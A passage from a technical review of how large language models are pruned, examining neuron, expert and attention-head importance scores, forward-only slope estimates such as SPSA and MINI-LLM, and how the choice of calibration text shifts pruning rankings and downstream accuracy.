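|hᵢwᵢ · s| = |hᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖s‖ · |cos θ|

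where θ is the angle between the neuron's outgoing weights and s. Activation times outgoing weight norm keeps the first two factors and drops the other two.

The last factor, |cos θ|, can vary enormously between neurons. A neuron whose outgoing weights are at right angles to s has no immediate effect on the loss, however large its contribution. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random direction has a cosine of around 1/64 with s, so a neuron closely aligned with s could affect the loss dozens of times as much as a typical neuron with the same score. The ranking would still be right if all neurons had about the same angle, but that seems unlikely in a trained network, where neurons have different functions.

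The other missing factor, ‖s‖, is the same for all neurons in a layer on a given token, but it differs between layers. A change of a given size may be harmless in one layer and serious in another, so comparing raw scores across the whole model is risky. An and colleagues therefore standardise FLAP's scores to give each layer the same mean and spread, then apply a single cutoff to all layers. This stops layers with large scores from dominating the ranking, but it assumes that the average neuron matters equally in every layer.

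*TENP* partly accounts for direction by projecting the neuron's contribution onto the combined output of all the neurons in its block, so a contribution at right angles to that output scores zero. This would be a good substitute for the slope if later layers mostly used the main direction of the output, but they may depend on a small component in another direction.

These scores are never negative, so they can't identify a neuron that makes the model worse. In the toy network, activation times outgoing weight gives the harmful neuron B the same score as A.

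### Pruning NVIDIA's own models

NVIDIA has made several of its smaller Nemotron language models by pruning larger ones with forward-pass scores. Muralidharan and colleagues started this work with Minitron, which cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion. To save the computation that gradients require, they scored neurons, attention heads and embedding channels together from forward passes on 1,024 text samples. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) used the same method. Groups outside NVIDIA have also used it, for example to make *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed model for Polish.

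NVIDIA's neuron scores are mostly versions of mean activation, with no outgoing weights. The details vary between papers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), which describes pruning a 12-billion-parameter model, aggregates each neuron's outputs. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, give the formula

Fᵢ = Σ |x · uᵢ|

where uᵢ contains neuron i's incoming weights and the sum runs over all tokens. Taken literally, this is the neuron's weighted input before the activation function. A neuron with a weighted input of −5 on every token would score five times as high as one with an input of 1, but with a ReLU-type function it would always output 0 and could go at no cost.

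Rescaling can also reorder these rankings. Nemotron Nano 2 uses a squared ReLU, which outputs max(0, z)². Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² leaves the model's output unchanged, but changes any score based on activations alone.

NVIDIA doesn't seem to have settled on one answer. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), from July, ranks neurons by their contribution to the output of their block, which brings the outgoing weights back in. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), from October, uses the *Star Elastic* score again to cut a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. The procedure for the October model has four steps:

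1. Run the original model on 8 million tokens and score its parts.
2. Sort the parts of each layer from highest to lowest score.
3. Train a small auxiliary network to decide how many parts each layer keeps, always starting from the top of the list.
4. Train the smaller model to imitate the original.

The third and fourth steps use gradients, but the ranking doesn't. The auxiliary network sets only how many parts to keep, and the ranking determines which ones. Keeping an important neuron that ranks low therefore requires keeping everything ranked above it.

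The resulting model averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, against 57.6 for the original. This is an impressive result for the whole procedure but weak evidence for the ranking, because the 120 billion tokens of imitation training could have restored much of what bad choices had removed. Retraining can even reverse which of two cuts looks better. In one of Muralidharan and colleagues' comparisons, a model that had lost some of its neurons and attention heads initially diverged less from the original's predictions than one that had also lost embedding channels (5.07 against 6.33). After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, it diverged more (0.42 against 0.37).

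For whole layers, NVIDIA's researchers measure the effect of removal directly, which is practical because a model has only a few dozen layers. Taghibakhshi and colleagues remove each layer in turn, compare the model's output scores with the original's, drop the layer whose removal changes them least, and repeat. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* reports that choosing layers by their effect on the loss did not give the most accurate models on other tasks, so it used their effect on accuracy in a common-sense reasoning test instead.

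### Scores for whole experts

Many current models, such as Mixtral, are mixtures of experts. A router selects the experts for each token and gives each selected expert a gate value, and these values usually add up to 1. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate value (*How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, 2026). The experts hold most of the parameters, so removing whole experts saves a lot of memory.

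Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score an expert by the average size of its weighted output:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ · ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens for which the router selects expert j

Here gⱼ is the gate value and fⱼ is the expert's output. This score is the expert version of activation times outgoing weight norm, and rescaling the neurons inside an expert doesn't affect it. Both *Star Elastic* and the October Nemotron model use REAP to rank experts. Lasby and colleagues also released their own pruned models. They report losing at most 2% accuracy on code generation after removing half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2.

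REAP averages only over the tokens that use the expert, which has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose the router selects expert P for half of all tokens, with a weighted output of size 1, and expert Q for 1% of tokens, with a weighted output of size 10. REAP ranks Q first, by 10 to 1. Averaging over all tokens would rank P first, by 0.5 to 0.1, while averaging the squared size over all tokens would rank Q first, by 1 to 0.5. Routing frequency cancels out of REAP's formula, as Lasby and colleagues intended, although Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe REAP as taking it into account. Leaving frequency out protects specialised experts that are rarely used on the calibration text, but it may also protect some that are rarely used on any text.

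REAP's score leaves out the replacement, too. When an expert is missing, the router selects the next one on its list, so the main part of the error is

gⱼfⱼ − gᵢ′fᵢ

where i is the replacement and gᵢ′ is its new gate value. If the replacement produces the same output with the same gate value, removing expert j costs nothing, however high its score. If the replacement produces the opposite output, the error is twice as large as the score suggests. Lasby and colleagues include the replacement in their analysis and derive an upper limit on this error, gⱼ(‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖), but their score keeps only the removed expert's part.

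Newer methods restore some of the information that simpler scores leave out. *RAZOR* (2026) uses the outputs of the original experts and their replacement to calculate the change on each token, which takes some extra computation. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) looks for the set of experts that together best reproduces the layer's output, instead of giving each expert a fixed score. It can then adjust the weights of the remaining experts, much as SparseGPT does for single weights. It still treats each layer separately, without accounting for how later layers will process the altered output.

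## Estimating sensitivity with small random changes

Most proxy scores leave out how later layers use a unit's output. The slope of the loss with respect to a unit or weight includes this, and two forward passes give a rough estimate of all these slopes at once. The estimate is far too noisy to rank billions of weights, but it can work for a few hundred larger units.

### Two runs for every slope

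The obvious way to measure a slope without a backward pass is to raise one weight slightly, run the model, lower the weight by the same amount, and run the model again. A model with d weights needs 2d runs. Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, proposed changing all the weights together instead:

1. Draw a vector z with one independent random number for each weight, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability.
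2. Add εz to the weights, where ε is small, and record the loss.
3. Subtract εz from the original weights and record the loss on the same text.
4. Divide the difference in loss by 2ε and multiply the result by each weight's number in z.

The estimated slope for weight i is

ĝᵢ = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε × zᵢ

where θ stands for all the weights. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, divides by zᵢ instead, which is the same thing when zᵢ is +1 or −1. The fraction is identical for every weight, so two runs suffice for a model of any size.

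Suppose a model has two weights, and the true slopes are 3 and 1. If z is (1, 1), the fraction is 3 + 1 = 4, and the estimates are 4 and 4. If z is (1, −1), the fraction is 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimates are 2 and −2. The estimates average to the true slopes, 3 and 1. But a single draw can't rank the weights, because it gives both of them estimates of the same size.

The general argument is similar. For small ε, the fraction is about g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_d z_d, where g is the true gradient. Multiplying by zᵢ gives

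gᵢzᵢ² + (the sum of gⱼzⱼzᵢ over all other weights j)

If the random numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, zᵢ² averages 1 and zⱼzᵢ averages 0, so only gᵢ is left.

### How noisy the estimate is

On any single draw, the cross terms don't vanish. With normally distributed z and n random directions, the variance of ĝᵢ is (‖g‖² + gᵢ²)/n, where ‖g‖ is the length of the whole gradient. The error for one weight therefore depends on the slopes of all the others. Added up over d weights, the expected squared error is

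(d + 1)/n × ‖g‖²

which agrees with the general formula that Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, give for random perturbations. The estimate's squared length then averages ‖g‖²(n + d + 1)/n, while its dot product with the true gradient averages ‖g‖². The cosine between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore about

√(n/(n + d + 1))

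The same formula applies to larger units, such as neurons or attention heads. Multiplying a unit's output by 1 + εzᵢ takes one random number per unit, however many weights the unit contains.

| Units nudged | Number | Cosine, 100 directions | Cosine, 1,000 directions | Directions for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 0.00012 | 0.0004 | 30 billion |
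| All feed-forward neurons of a small model | 250,880 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.1 million |
| Neurons in one of its layers | 8,960 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Attention heads | 336 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1,400 |

The ranking of single weights is close to random. With 100 directions, the noise in each weight's estimated slope is about a tenth of the length of the whole gradient. A weight's slope would be five times the noise only if it accounted for a quarter of the total squared slope, and even then thousands of the other 7 billion weights would have estimated slopes that large by chance.

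The method therefore suits coarse groups, such as heads or layers, though even there random directions aren't always the best choice. Nudging 336 heads one at a time takes 672 runs and has no cross terms, while 1,000 random directions take 2,000 runs and still leave some noise. Another option, with about 336 pairs of runs, is to choose patterns of +1 and −1 in which any two heads have the same sign in half of the patterns, so the cross terms cancel exactly. Random directions make more sense when the number of possible pairs of runs is well below the number of units.

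Even such poor estimates can train a language model. *FZOO* (2025) notes that the forward-only training method from Malladi and colleagues uses a single direction per step, and *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes the method as effective for fine-tuning. Training takes many steps, and errors from different steps partly cancel. But a ranking needs a good estimate for every weight at one fixed setting of the model, so success in fine-tuning is little evidence that the estimates can rank weights.

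Hübotter and colleagues discuss two ways to reduce the noise. The first is to nudge a layer's activations instead of its weights. In a layer with k neurons and q inputs per neuron, this cuts the number of random values from kq to k, although the advantage shrinks when nudging several layers at once. The second is to nudge weights mainly in directions spanned by the layer's recorded inputs, since a change at right angles to all the inputs has no effect. In their tests on fairly simple networks, the second method brought the estimates closer to the true gradient. It also biases them towards large inputs, which would distort a ranking unless corrected.

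### MINI-LLM

Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2024), in *MINI-LLM*, built a pruning score from these estimates:

Sᵢ = |wᵢ · ĝᵢ · xᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ is its input activation. The score is the Wanda score multiplied by an estimated slope. The product of weight and slope alone approximates the change in loss from removing the weight. A weight's slope already contains its input, so multiplying by xᵢ counts the input twice. Cheng and colleagues describe the combined score as heuristic.

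Cheng and colleagues combined the scores within each neuron and attention head, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the smaller models on about 50,000 instruction examples. They mainly compared their method with LLM-Pruner, which uses true gradients, but also with versions of Wanda and SparseGPT that they adapted to remove whole units. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with 30% of the parameters removed.

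| Method | LLaMA-7B | BLOOM-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12.6 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| LLM-Pruner | 21.6 | 58.1 | 42.9 |
| MINI-LLM | 24.3 | 54.1 | 40.9 |
| SparseGPT | 26.8 | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| Wanda | 27.1 | 84.9 | 82.9 |
| Weight magnitude | 31.1 | 79.8 | 76.1 |

MINI-LLM beat every other method that doesn't use true gradients, and on two of the models it also beat LLM-Pruner. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B took 22 GB of memory with MINI-LLM and 40 GB with LLM-Pruner. Cheng and colleagues also report that MINI-LLM scored higher than LLM-Pruner on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but the pruned models all scored around 25%, which is what guessing would give.

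These results are hard to explain from the method as written. By default, MINI-LLM uses a single random direction, so the loss multiplies every weight's score by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking. Since Cheng and colleagues divide by zᵢ, the ranking depends only on |wᵢxᵢ|/|zᵢ|, which is Wanda's score divided by a random number. It would be the same whatever text they measured the loss on. Even ten directions, one for each text sample they used for the gradient, would give a cosine of only about 0.00004.

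Yet the gap to Wanda is large, and leaving out xᵢ barely narrows it. On OPT-6.7B, scoring by the estimated slope and the weight alone gave a perplexity of 43.9. By the same reasoning, this importance score is weight magnitude with a random factor. The channels MINI-LLM removed also overlapped more with LLM-Pruner's than Wanda's did, which suggests that more than chance was involved. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, or the shared choices about how to group weights matter more than the slopes. Rerunning the experiment with random numbers in place of the estimated slopes would show how much the loss contributes. Until then, MINI-LLM is weak evidence that forward passes can supply useful slopes for single weights.

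Later work has made true gradients easier to compute, which weakens the case for estimating them. *TriSP* (2026) describes methods that need far less memory for gradients because they compute importance from small adapter matrices added to the model. One of these methods, LoRAPrune, can prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

*ZOO-Prune* (2025) also uses random estimates, but on a much smaller set of units, to decide which image tokens a vision-language model can drop. Rankings computed at the image encoder agreed only moderately with those computed at the projection layer, which passes its output to the language model. Their rank correlations were 0.55 and 0.49 on two datasets, so the ranking depends a good deal on where the random changes are applied.

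### Shifting one neuron over a range

Nudging one neuron at a time avoids the cross terms and shows over what range the effect stays linear. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) did this in seven language models, using factual prompts such as a question about the capital of Japan. They shifted one neuron's activation by between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer each time. The slope of a line fitted to the results is the neuron's empirical gradient.

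A neuron counted as linear on a prompt if the correlation between shift and probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In six of the models, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons passed. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, with 65%.

Most randomly chosen neurons have tiny effects, which could make the test for linearity too easy. But the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt were linear almost as often. In Llama2-7B, 94% of them were linear, compared with 97% of random neurons. In the larger of two BERT models, the figures were 88% and 92%.

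The relation weakened with larger shifts and when several neurons were shifted at once. With 4,096 neurons shifted by up to 0.5 each, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was at least 0.7 in the two models tested. With shifts of up to 2, it was just above 0.5 in Llama2-7B. Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to local linearity, meaning that almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance.

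The empirical gradients closely matched the true gradients in size, with an average correlation of 0.96, but often had the opposite sign. This is strange because a small upward shift should change the output at the rate and in the direction the gradient gives. Zhao and colleagues correct the mismatch by flipping the sign for neurons with negative activations. This correction would be needed if their "positive" shifts moved activations away from zero instead of upwards. The sign mismatch wouldn't affect a ranking by size.

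If a neuron's activation is between −2 and 2, setting it to zero is a change within the range tested, so the slope multiplied by the activation should predict the effect of zero ablation reasonably well, at least for that prompt and answer. But the full procedure takes 100 runs per neuron and prompt, or about 35 million runs for Llama2-7B on one prompt. Ablating each neuron directly would take about 350,000 runs.

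### Why a nudge does not predict a removal

Changing a weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about gδ + ½hδ², where g is the slope and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Removing a weight w means setting δ to −w, so

damage ≈ −gw + ½hw²

A small nudge up and down measures only g, because the curvature term is the same in both directions and cancels.

Suppose a weight equals 2 and the loss depends on it as (w − 2)². The slope is 0, but removing the weight raises the loss by 4. Another weight equals 0.01 and has a slope of −1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.01. Ranking by slope, or by slope times weight, puts the second weight first, even though removing the first raises the loss about 400 times as much.

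Training aims for a minimum of the average loss, where the slope for every weight is 0, however much the model needs that weight. According to *Beyond Size* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023), two classic pruning methods, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, ignored the slope for this reason and relied on the curvature. Cheng and colleagues reply that slopes are not close to zero on text that differs from the training data. That may be true, but the ranking then depends on how the calibration text differs from the training text, and the curvature term remains.

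Das and colleagues partly avoid the problem by taking the absolute value of the slope on each calibration sample before combining the samples. Slopes of 1 and −1 on two samples average to 0, but their absolute values show that the weight affects both predictions. Random changes scored on the average loss miss this effect. Estimating the slope separately for each sample would capture it, but would also keep all the noise in the estimates.

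Forward passes can also measure curvature, by comparing the losses after an upward and a downward nudge with the intact network's loss. For neuron A in the earlier toy network, the slope alone gives a predicted damage of 0.54 on the first input. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 0.93, close to the actual 1.00. However, nudging a single unit up and down takes two altered runs, while removing it takes one and measures the damage directly. Nudging saves runs only when many units are nudged together, and the estimates are then noisy.

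Even exact slopes and curvatures can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 10 points, and one neuron contributes 20 points to that lead. The loss is almost flat there, so the slope predicts that removing the neuron will raise the loss by only 0.0009. Adding the curvature raises the prediction to 0.01. Removing the neuron actually leaves the right answer 10 points behind and raises the loss by 10, a thousand times the second prediction.

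Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bypass Back-propagation*, keep the idea of random changes but switch units off completely. Each unit has a probability sᵢ of staying in the model. At each step, the method draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked models, and estimates how the expected loss changes with sᵢ as

(L − average recent loss) × (mᵢ − sᵢ) / (sᵢ(1 − sᵢ))

where mᵢ is 1 if the unit stayed and 0 if it didn't. Units that stayed in better-than-average models become more likely to stay next time. Pruning a 13-billion-parameter model took 2.7 hours and about 35 GB of memory on one graphics card.

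Unlike Bonsai's regression, this method doesn't assume that the effects of units add up. But each step still uses a single loss value to judge thousands of units, so one step is about as noisy as a random nudge, and the method relies on many steps to average out the noise. The final probabilities describe how useful each unit is alongside the others likely to stay, so they don't rank units by their importance in the intact model.

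## How rankings change with the inputs used

Any score computed from data depends on the calibration set, so changing that set can change the ranking. If the new set is a fresh sample of the same kind of text, the ranking changes by chance, and using larger samples reduces the change. Switching to a different kind of text changes what the score measures, and larger samples don't correct for that.

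### One neuron on two corpora

Suppose a layer has a steady neuron, which outputs 1 on every token, and a code neuron, which outputs 10 on certain tokens typical of program code and 0 on all others. Their outgoing weights have the same length, so we can rank them by mean squared activation alone.

| Calibration text | How often the code neuron fires | Steady neuron's score | Code neuron's score |
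|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Program code | 1 token in 10 | 1 | 10 |

The code neuron ranks last on the articles and first on the code. Drawing new samples of articles would almost never reveal this difference. A typical calibration set of 128 texts with 2,048 tokens each has 262,144 tokens, so the code neuron would fire about 262 times, give or take 16. Its score would stay close to 0.1, and split-half agreement would be perfect.

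With only 4,096 tokens, the neuron would fire about four times, and its score would have a standard deviation of about half its mean. Chance could easily change its rank relative to neurons with similar scores.

If the two corpora are mixed, the ranking still depends on how much code someone chose to include. When a fraction f of the tokens comes from code, the code neuron's score is 0.1 + 9.9f, which exceeds the steady neuron's score once code makes up more than about 9% of the sample.

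### How far real rankings move

In their work on GPrune-LLM, Liu and colleagues compared importance rankings of feed-forward neurons computed from different inputs. The median rank correlation was 0.98 when they drew a new sample from the same corpus, and 0.62 when they switched between WikiText2, which contains Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank (PTB), which contains Wall Street Journal news.

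If pruning removes the bottom half of the neurons, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that about 6% of the neurons removed under one ranking would be kept under the other. At 0.62, the figure is about 28%. These estimates assume that the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Both corpora are edited English prose, so switching to code or another language would probably change the rankings more.

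To measure how far a single neuron moves, Liu and colleagues define its rank drift as

dᵢ = |r_A(i) − r_B(i)| / (N − 1)

where r_A(i) and r_B(i) are the neuron's ranks within its layer on the two corpora, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 11,008 neurons, moving from rank 2,000 to rank 7,504 gives a drift of 0.5. Some neurons drifted sharply when the corpus changed, while others hardly moved, so the median correlation describes neither group well.

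Despite the 0.98, resampling can sometimes do harm. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) pruned Llama-3.1-8B with a gradient-based score and calibration batches of only 4,096 tokens, all from one corpus of books. At 50% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 72.3 without batch selection. They then drew many batches, pruned the original model once with each, and kept the batch whose pruned model stayed closest to the original's predictions on held-out text. This lowered perplexity to 48.9, against 8.5 for the unpruned model. Batches from the same corpus therefore led to very different models, although two random batches would usually differ by less, because the 48.9 comes from a batch selected as the best of many.

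### Grouping neurons by how much they drift

GPrune-LLM starts from an existing score, such as FLAP's, and uses a second corpus to correct the ranking:

1. Group the neurons in each layer so that members of a group have similar weights and similar rank drift.
2. Pick out the groups with the highest drift, except those with very high scores on the main corpus. Check which corpus gives the more repeatable order within each of these groups, and use that corpus to score the group.
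3. Learn a separate cutoff for each group by gradient descent, within a limit on the model's total size.

The third step uses gradients, so the method as a whole isn't gradient-free even when the scores are. That step also accounts for most of the improvement. The table gives average accuracy on seven commonsense tests after Liu and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-2-7B without retraining. The intact model scores 62.9%.

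| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLAP alone | 41.5% |
| With learned cutoffs for arbitrary groups of equal size | 44.9% |
| With learned cutoffs for groups based on weights and drift | 45.2% |
| With rescoring as well | 46.4% |

Learned cutoffs alone account for 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained. Grouping by drift adds about 0.3, less than the standard deviation of 0.6 that Liu and colleagues found across three random seeds of a similar version. Rescoring adds 1.2. Their evidence that rankings drift is therefore much stronger than their evidence that correcting for drift helps.

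In the fifth of the groups with the most drift, GPrune-LLM kept 35% of the neurons, while FLAP kept 44%. Removing more of these neurons makes sense if they respond only to quirks of one corpus. But the code neuron in the example would drift too, and the seven tests wouldn't detect its loss because none of them involves programming or mathematics. Choosing the corpus that gives the more repeatable order doesn't protect such a neuron either, because it ranks low on encyclopedia articles every time.

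### Does the choice of calibration text matter?

Researchers have disagreed about how much the choice of inputs affects the pruned model. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Williams and Aletras compared six calibration sources in 2024 and found only modest differences in average accuracy on general tests.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result on similar tests. They used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with four calibration sets. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across the sets. Scores for other abilities varied far more. The table gives scores as percentages of the intact model's. "General" covers trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage.

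| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Even mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The two findings are compatible, because commonsense scores barely depend on the calibration text. Even a broader average can stay almost the same when the scores within it change in opposite directions. With Wanda, the overall averages for four single sources were within 0.92 points of each other, while general scores varied by 7.2 points and code scores by 7.1.

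The effect of the mathematics text isn't limited to one test's format. Xu and colleagues also ran tests that played no part in building the calibration sets. On those tests, a model calibrated on GSM8K's training questions kept 84.5% of its mathematics score and only 7.0% of its code score. These results matter because MetaMath is based on the same training questions, and GSM8K is one of the two main mathematics tests, so the mathematics text could have helped only because it resembled the test.

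A more serious problem for studying rankings is that SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the remaining weights. Wanda doesn't, so comparing the two methods' mathematics scores gives a rough idea of how much the ranking matters by itself.

| Model and pruning method | Web text | Mathematics problems | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 14.5 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda | 12.4 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
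| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 25.8 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 28.2 | 52.9 | 47.7 |

With Wanda, the gap between web text and mathematics problems shrinks from 37.7 points to 5.5 on LLaMA. This may be partly because Wanda destroyed most of that model's mathematical ability whichever text was used, leaving little room for a difference. On Qwen, the gap is still 24.7 points. Changing only the ranking can therefore determine whether a model keeps half of its mathematical ability or about a quarter.

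### Sparsity and sample size

The choice of text matters more as more weights are removed. The table gives Xu and colleagues' average scores over the four abilities for LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with SparseGPT.

| Weights removed | Web text | Even mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3 | 97.9 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 81.7 | 91.3 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 62.1 | 79.3 | 17.2 |
| 60% | 40.0 | 58.8 | 18.8 |

A likely reason is that the lowest-ranked weights matter little on any text, so light pruning is fairly safe with any reasonable calibration set. Heavier pruning reaches weights that matter only for some kinds of text. This may also help explain the modest effects in the 2024 study, which removed at most 50% of the weights.

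Adding more text of the same kind seems to have much less effect. Liu and colleagues varied the number of calibration samples per corpus from 128 to 2,048, and accuracy stayed between 45.7% and 46.7% with no clear trend. But they tested GPrune-LLM as a whole, not just its ranking, and the smaller samples needed more rounds of training for the cutoffs, which may have made up for poorer scores. Eswar and colleagues provide better evidence about the ranking itself. They found that 8 samples ranked rows by mean activation almost exactly as 128 did.

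### Adding charts to a set of photographs

Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how changing the calibration data affected which individual experts were pruned. Kim removed half of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that accepts both images and text.

Kim scores an expert by how much a layer's output changes when that expert is removed. A large change on text tokens counts in favour of keeping the expert, while a large change on image tokens that receive little attention from the text, which are mostly background, counts against it. Kim first calibrated the model on 1,000 images with long captions, mainly natural scenes, and then on a 1,000-sample set that included 300 charts with written reasoning about them.

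| Part of the score computed on the new set | Decisions that changed, out of 6,144 |
|---|---|
| Image part only | 248 |
| Text part only | 776 |
| Both | 760 |

Since the number of experts removed is fixed, 776 changed decisions mean that 388 experts replaced 388 others. Kim concludes that the sensitivity to the calibration data comes mostly from the text part. That seems right, but part of the threefold difference arises because the score weights the text part at 0.7 and the image part at 0.3 in this model. In another model, InternVL3.5, the two parts were about equally stable when Kim switched from captioned images to charts, with rank correlations of about 0.50 for text and 0.56 for low-attention image tokens. A ranking based on all image tokens had a correlation of about 0.

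The changed decisions greatly affected performance on charts. On ChartQA, which tests models on questions about charts, the intact Qwen model scored 85.3, while the pruned model scored 69.6 with the original calibration set and 83.5 with the mixed one. The mixed set also raised the score on one of three other tests by 4.1 points and barely changed the other two. Cutting the original set to as few as 100 samples lowered the ChartQA score by at most 3.5 points. Replacing 300 captioned images with charts therefore raised the score far more than adding 900 captioned images did.

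### Which outputs to score

A score based on loss also depends on which tokens count towards the loss. Mishra tested this on attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The calibration set contained 128 school mathematics problems that the model had solved correctly. Mishra mean-ablated each head and measured the rise in loss on either the reasoning tokens or the final answer tokens.

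Scoring importance on the final answer tokens leaves very little to measure, because the reasoning usually states the answer already and the model only has to copy it. The intact models' loss on these tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. In the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance. Rankings by answer tokens had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.35 with rankings by reasoning tokens.

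Mishra then removed the lowest-ranked heads and tested the models on new problems from GSM8K. In a preliminary sweep, removing that many heads had roughly halved the model's accuracy.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
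| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter models is convincing. Both models lost accuracy with all five calibration samples and could then solve almost none of the problems. The 7-billion-parameter results are inconclusive because Mishra used only three samples and they disagreed. For the DeepSeek model, the three differences were −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points. All the samples came from the same pool of problems, so this is another case where resampling had a large effect. Accuracy falls steeply around the number of heads removed, so small changes in the ranking can change accuracy a lot.

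Mishra attributes the poor rankings to the lack of signal in the answer tokens, but another of Mishra's experiments suggests that this doesn't fully explain them. Deleting the reasoning from the input makes the answer hard to predict again and raises the loss on it by 1.2 to 1.7. Yet ranking heads by that loss still lowered scores by 27.6 and 35.9 points in the two smaller models, at least as much as before. The simpler explanation is that GSM8K requires a model to produce a chain of reasoning, and only the loss on reasoning tokens measures how well it does this. For a task where the model answers directly, the answer tokens could be the right ones to score.

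### Mixed and self-generated calibration sets

The obvious remedy is a mixed calibration set. Xu and colleagues used equal shares of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics, keeping the total at 128 sequences. When they pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, the mix gave an average score 8.8 points higher than the best of 15 single sources. It also gave the highest average on the separate tests.

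The exact shares mattered little when they were close to equal, but larger changes brought the trade-off back. Tripling the share of code relative to the others raised the code score from 52.3 to 58.5 but lowered the mathematics score from 37.8 to 28.1. A mixed set can spread the damage better, but pruning still removes the same number of weights.

Mixing doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues pooled WikiText2 and PTB to compute FLAP's scores, perplexity on PTB improved from 152 to 121, but average accuracy on the commonsense tests fell from 41.5% to 40.7%. Averaging the scores or ranks from the two corpora gave similar results. Unlike Xu and colleagues' mix, neither corpus resembles the tests, so adding the second one added little of what the tests require. The pruning method and the sparsity also matter. When Xu and colleagues used Wanda to remove 40% of LLaMA's weights, the even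 mix averaged 82.7 over the four abilities, compared with 83.9 for Wikipedia text alone.

The model can also generate its own calibration text, which is useful when no suitable corpus is available. Xu and colleagues tested two earlier methods that do this, Self-Cal and SGS. When they used SparseGPT to prune LLaMA to 60% sparsity, the model averaged 46.7 with Self-Cal and 44.3 with SGS, better than with web text (40.0) but well below the even mix (58.8).

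Their own method, IGSP, prompts the model separately for each of the four kinds of text, discards texts whose perplexity is unusual for their kind, and prefers those with few repeated phrases. Some evidence supports the preference for varied text. Across the 15 single sources, those with more repeated four-word sequences preserved general ability less well under Wanda (rank correlation −0.79). This was the only one of 48 such correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

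IGSP averaged 57.1 on LLaMA, close to the even mix, and 75.8 on Qwen, slightly above the mix's 74.0. Without the separate prompts, its average on LLaMA fell to 44.8, about the same as the earlier methods. Most of its advantage therefore depends on someone listing the abilities the model should keep, and that list came from the categories used in the evaluation.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

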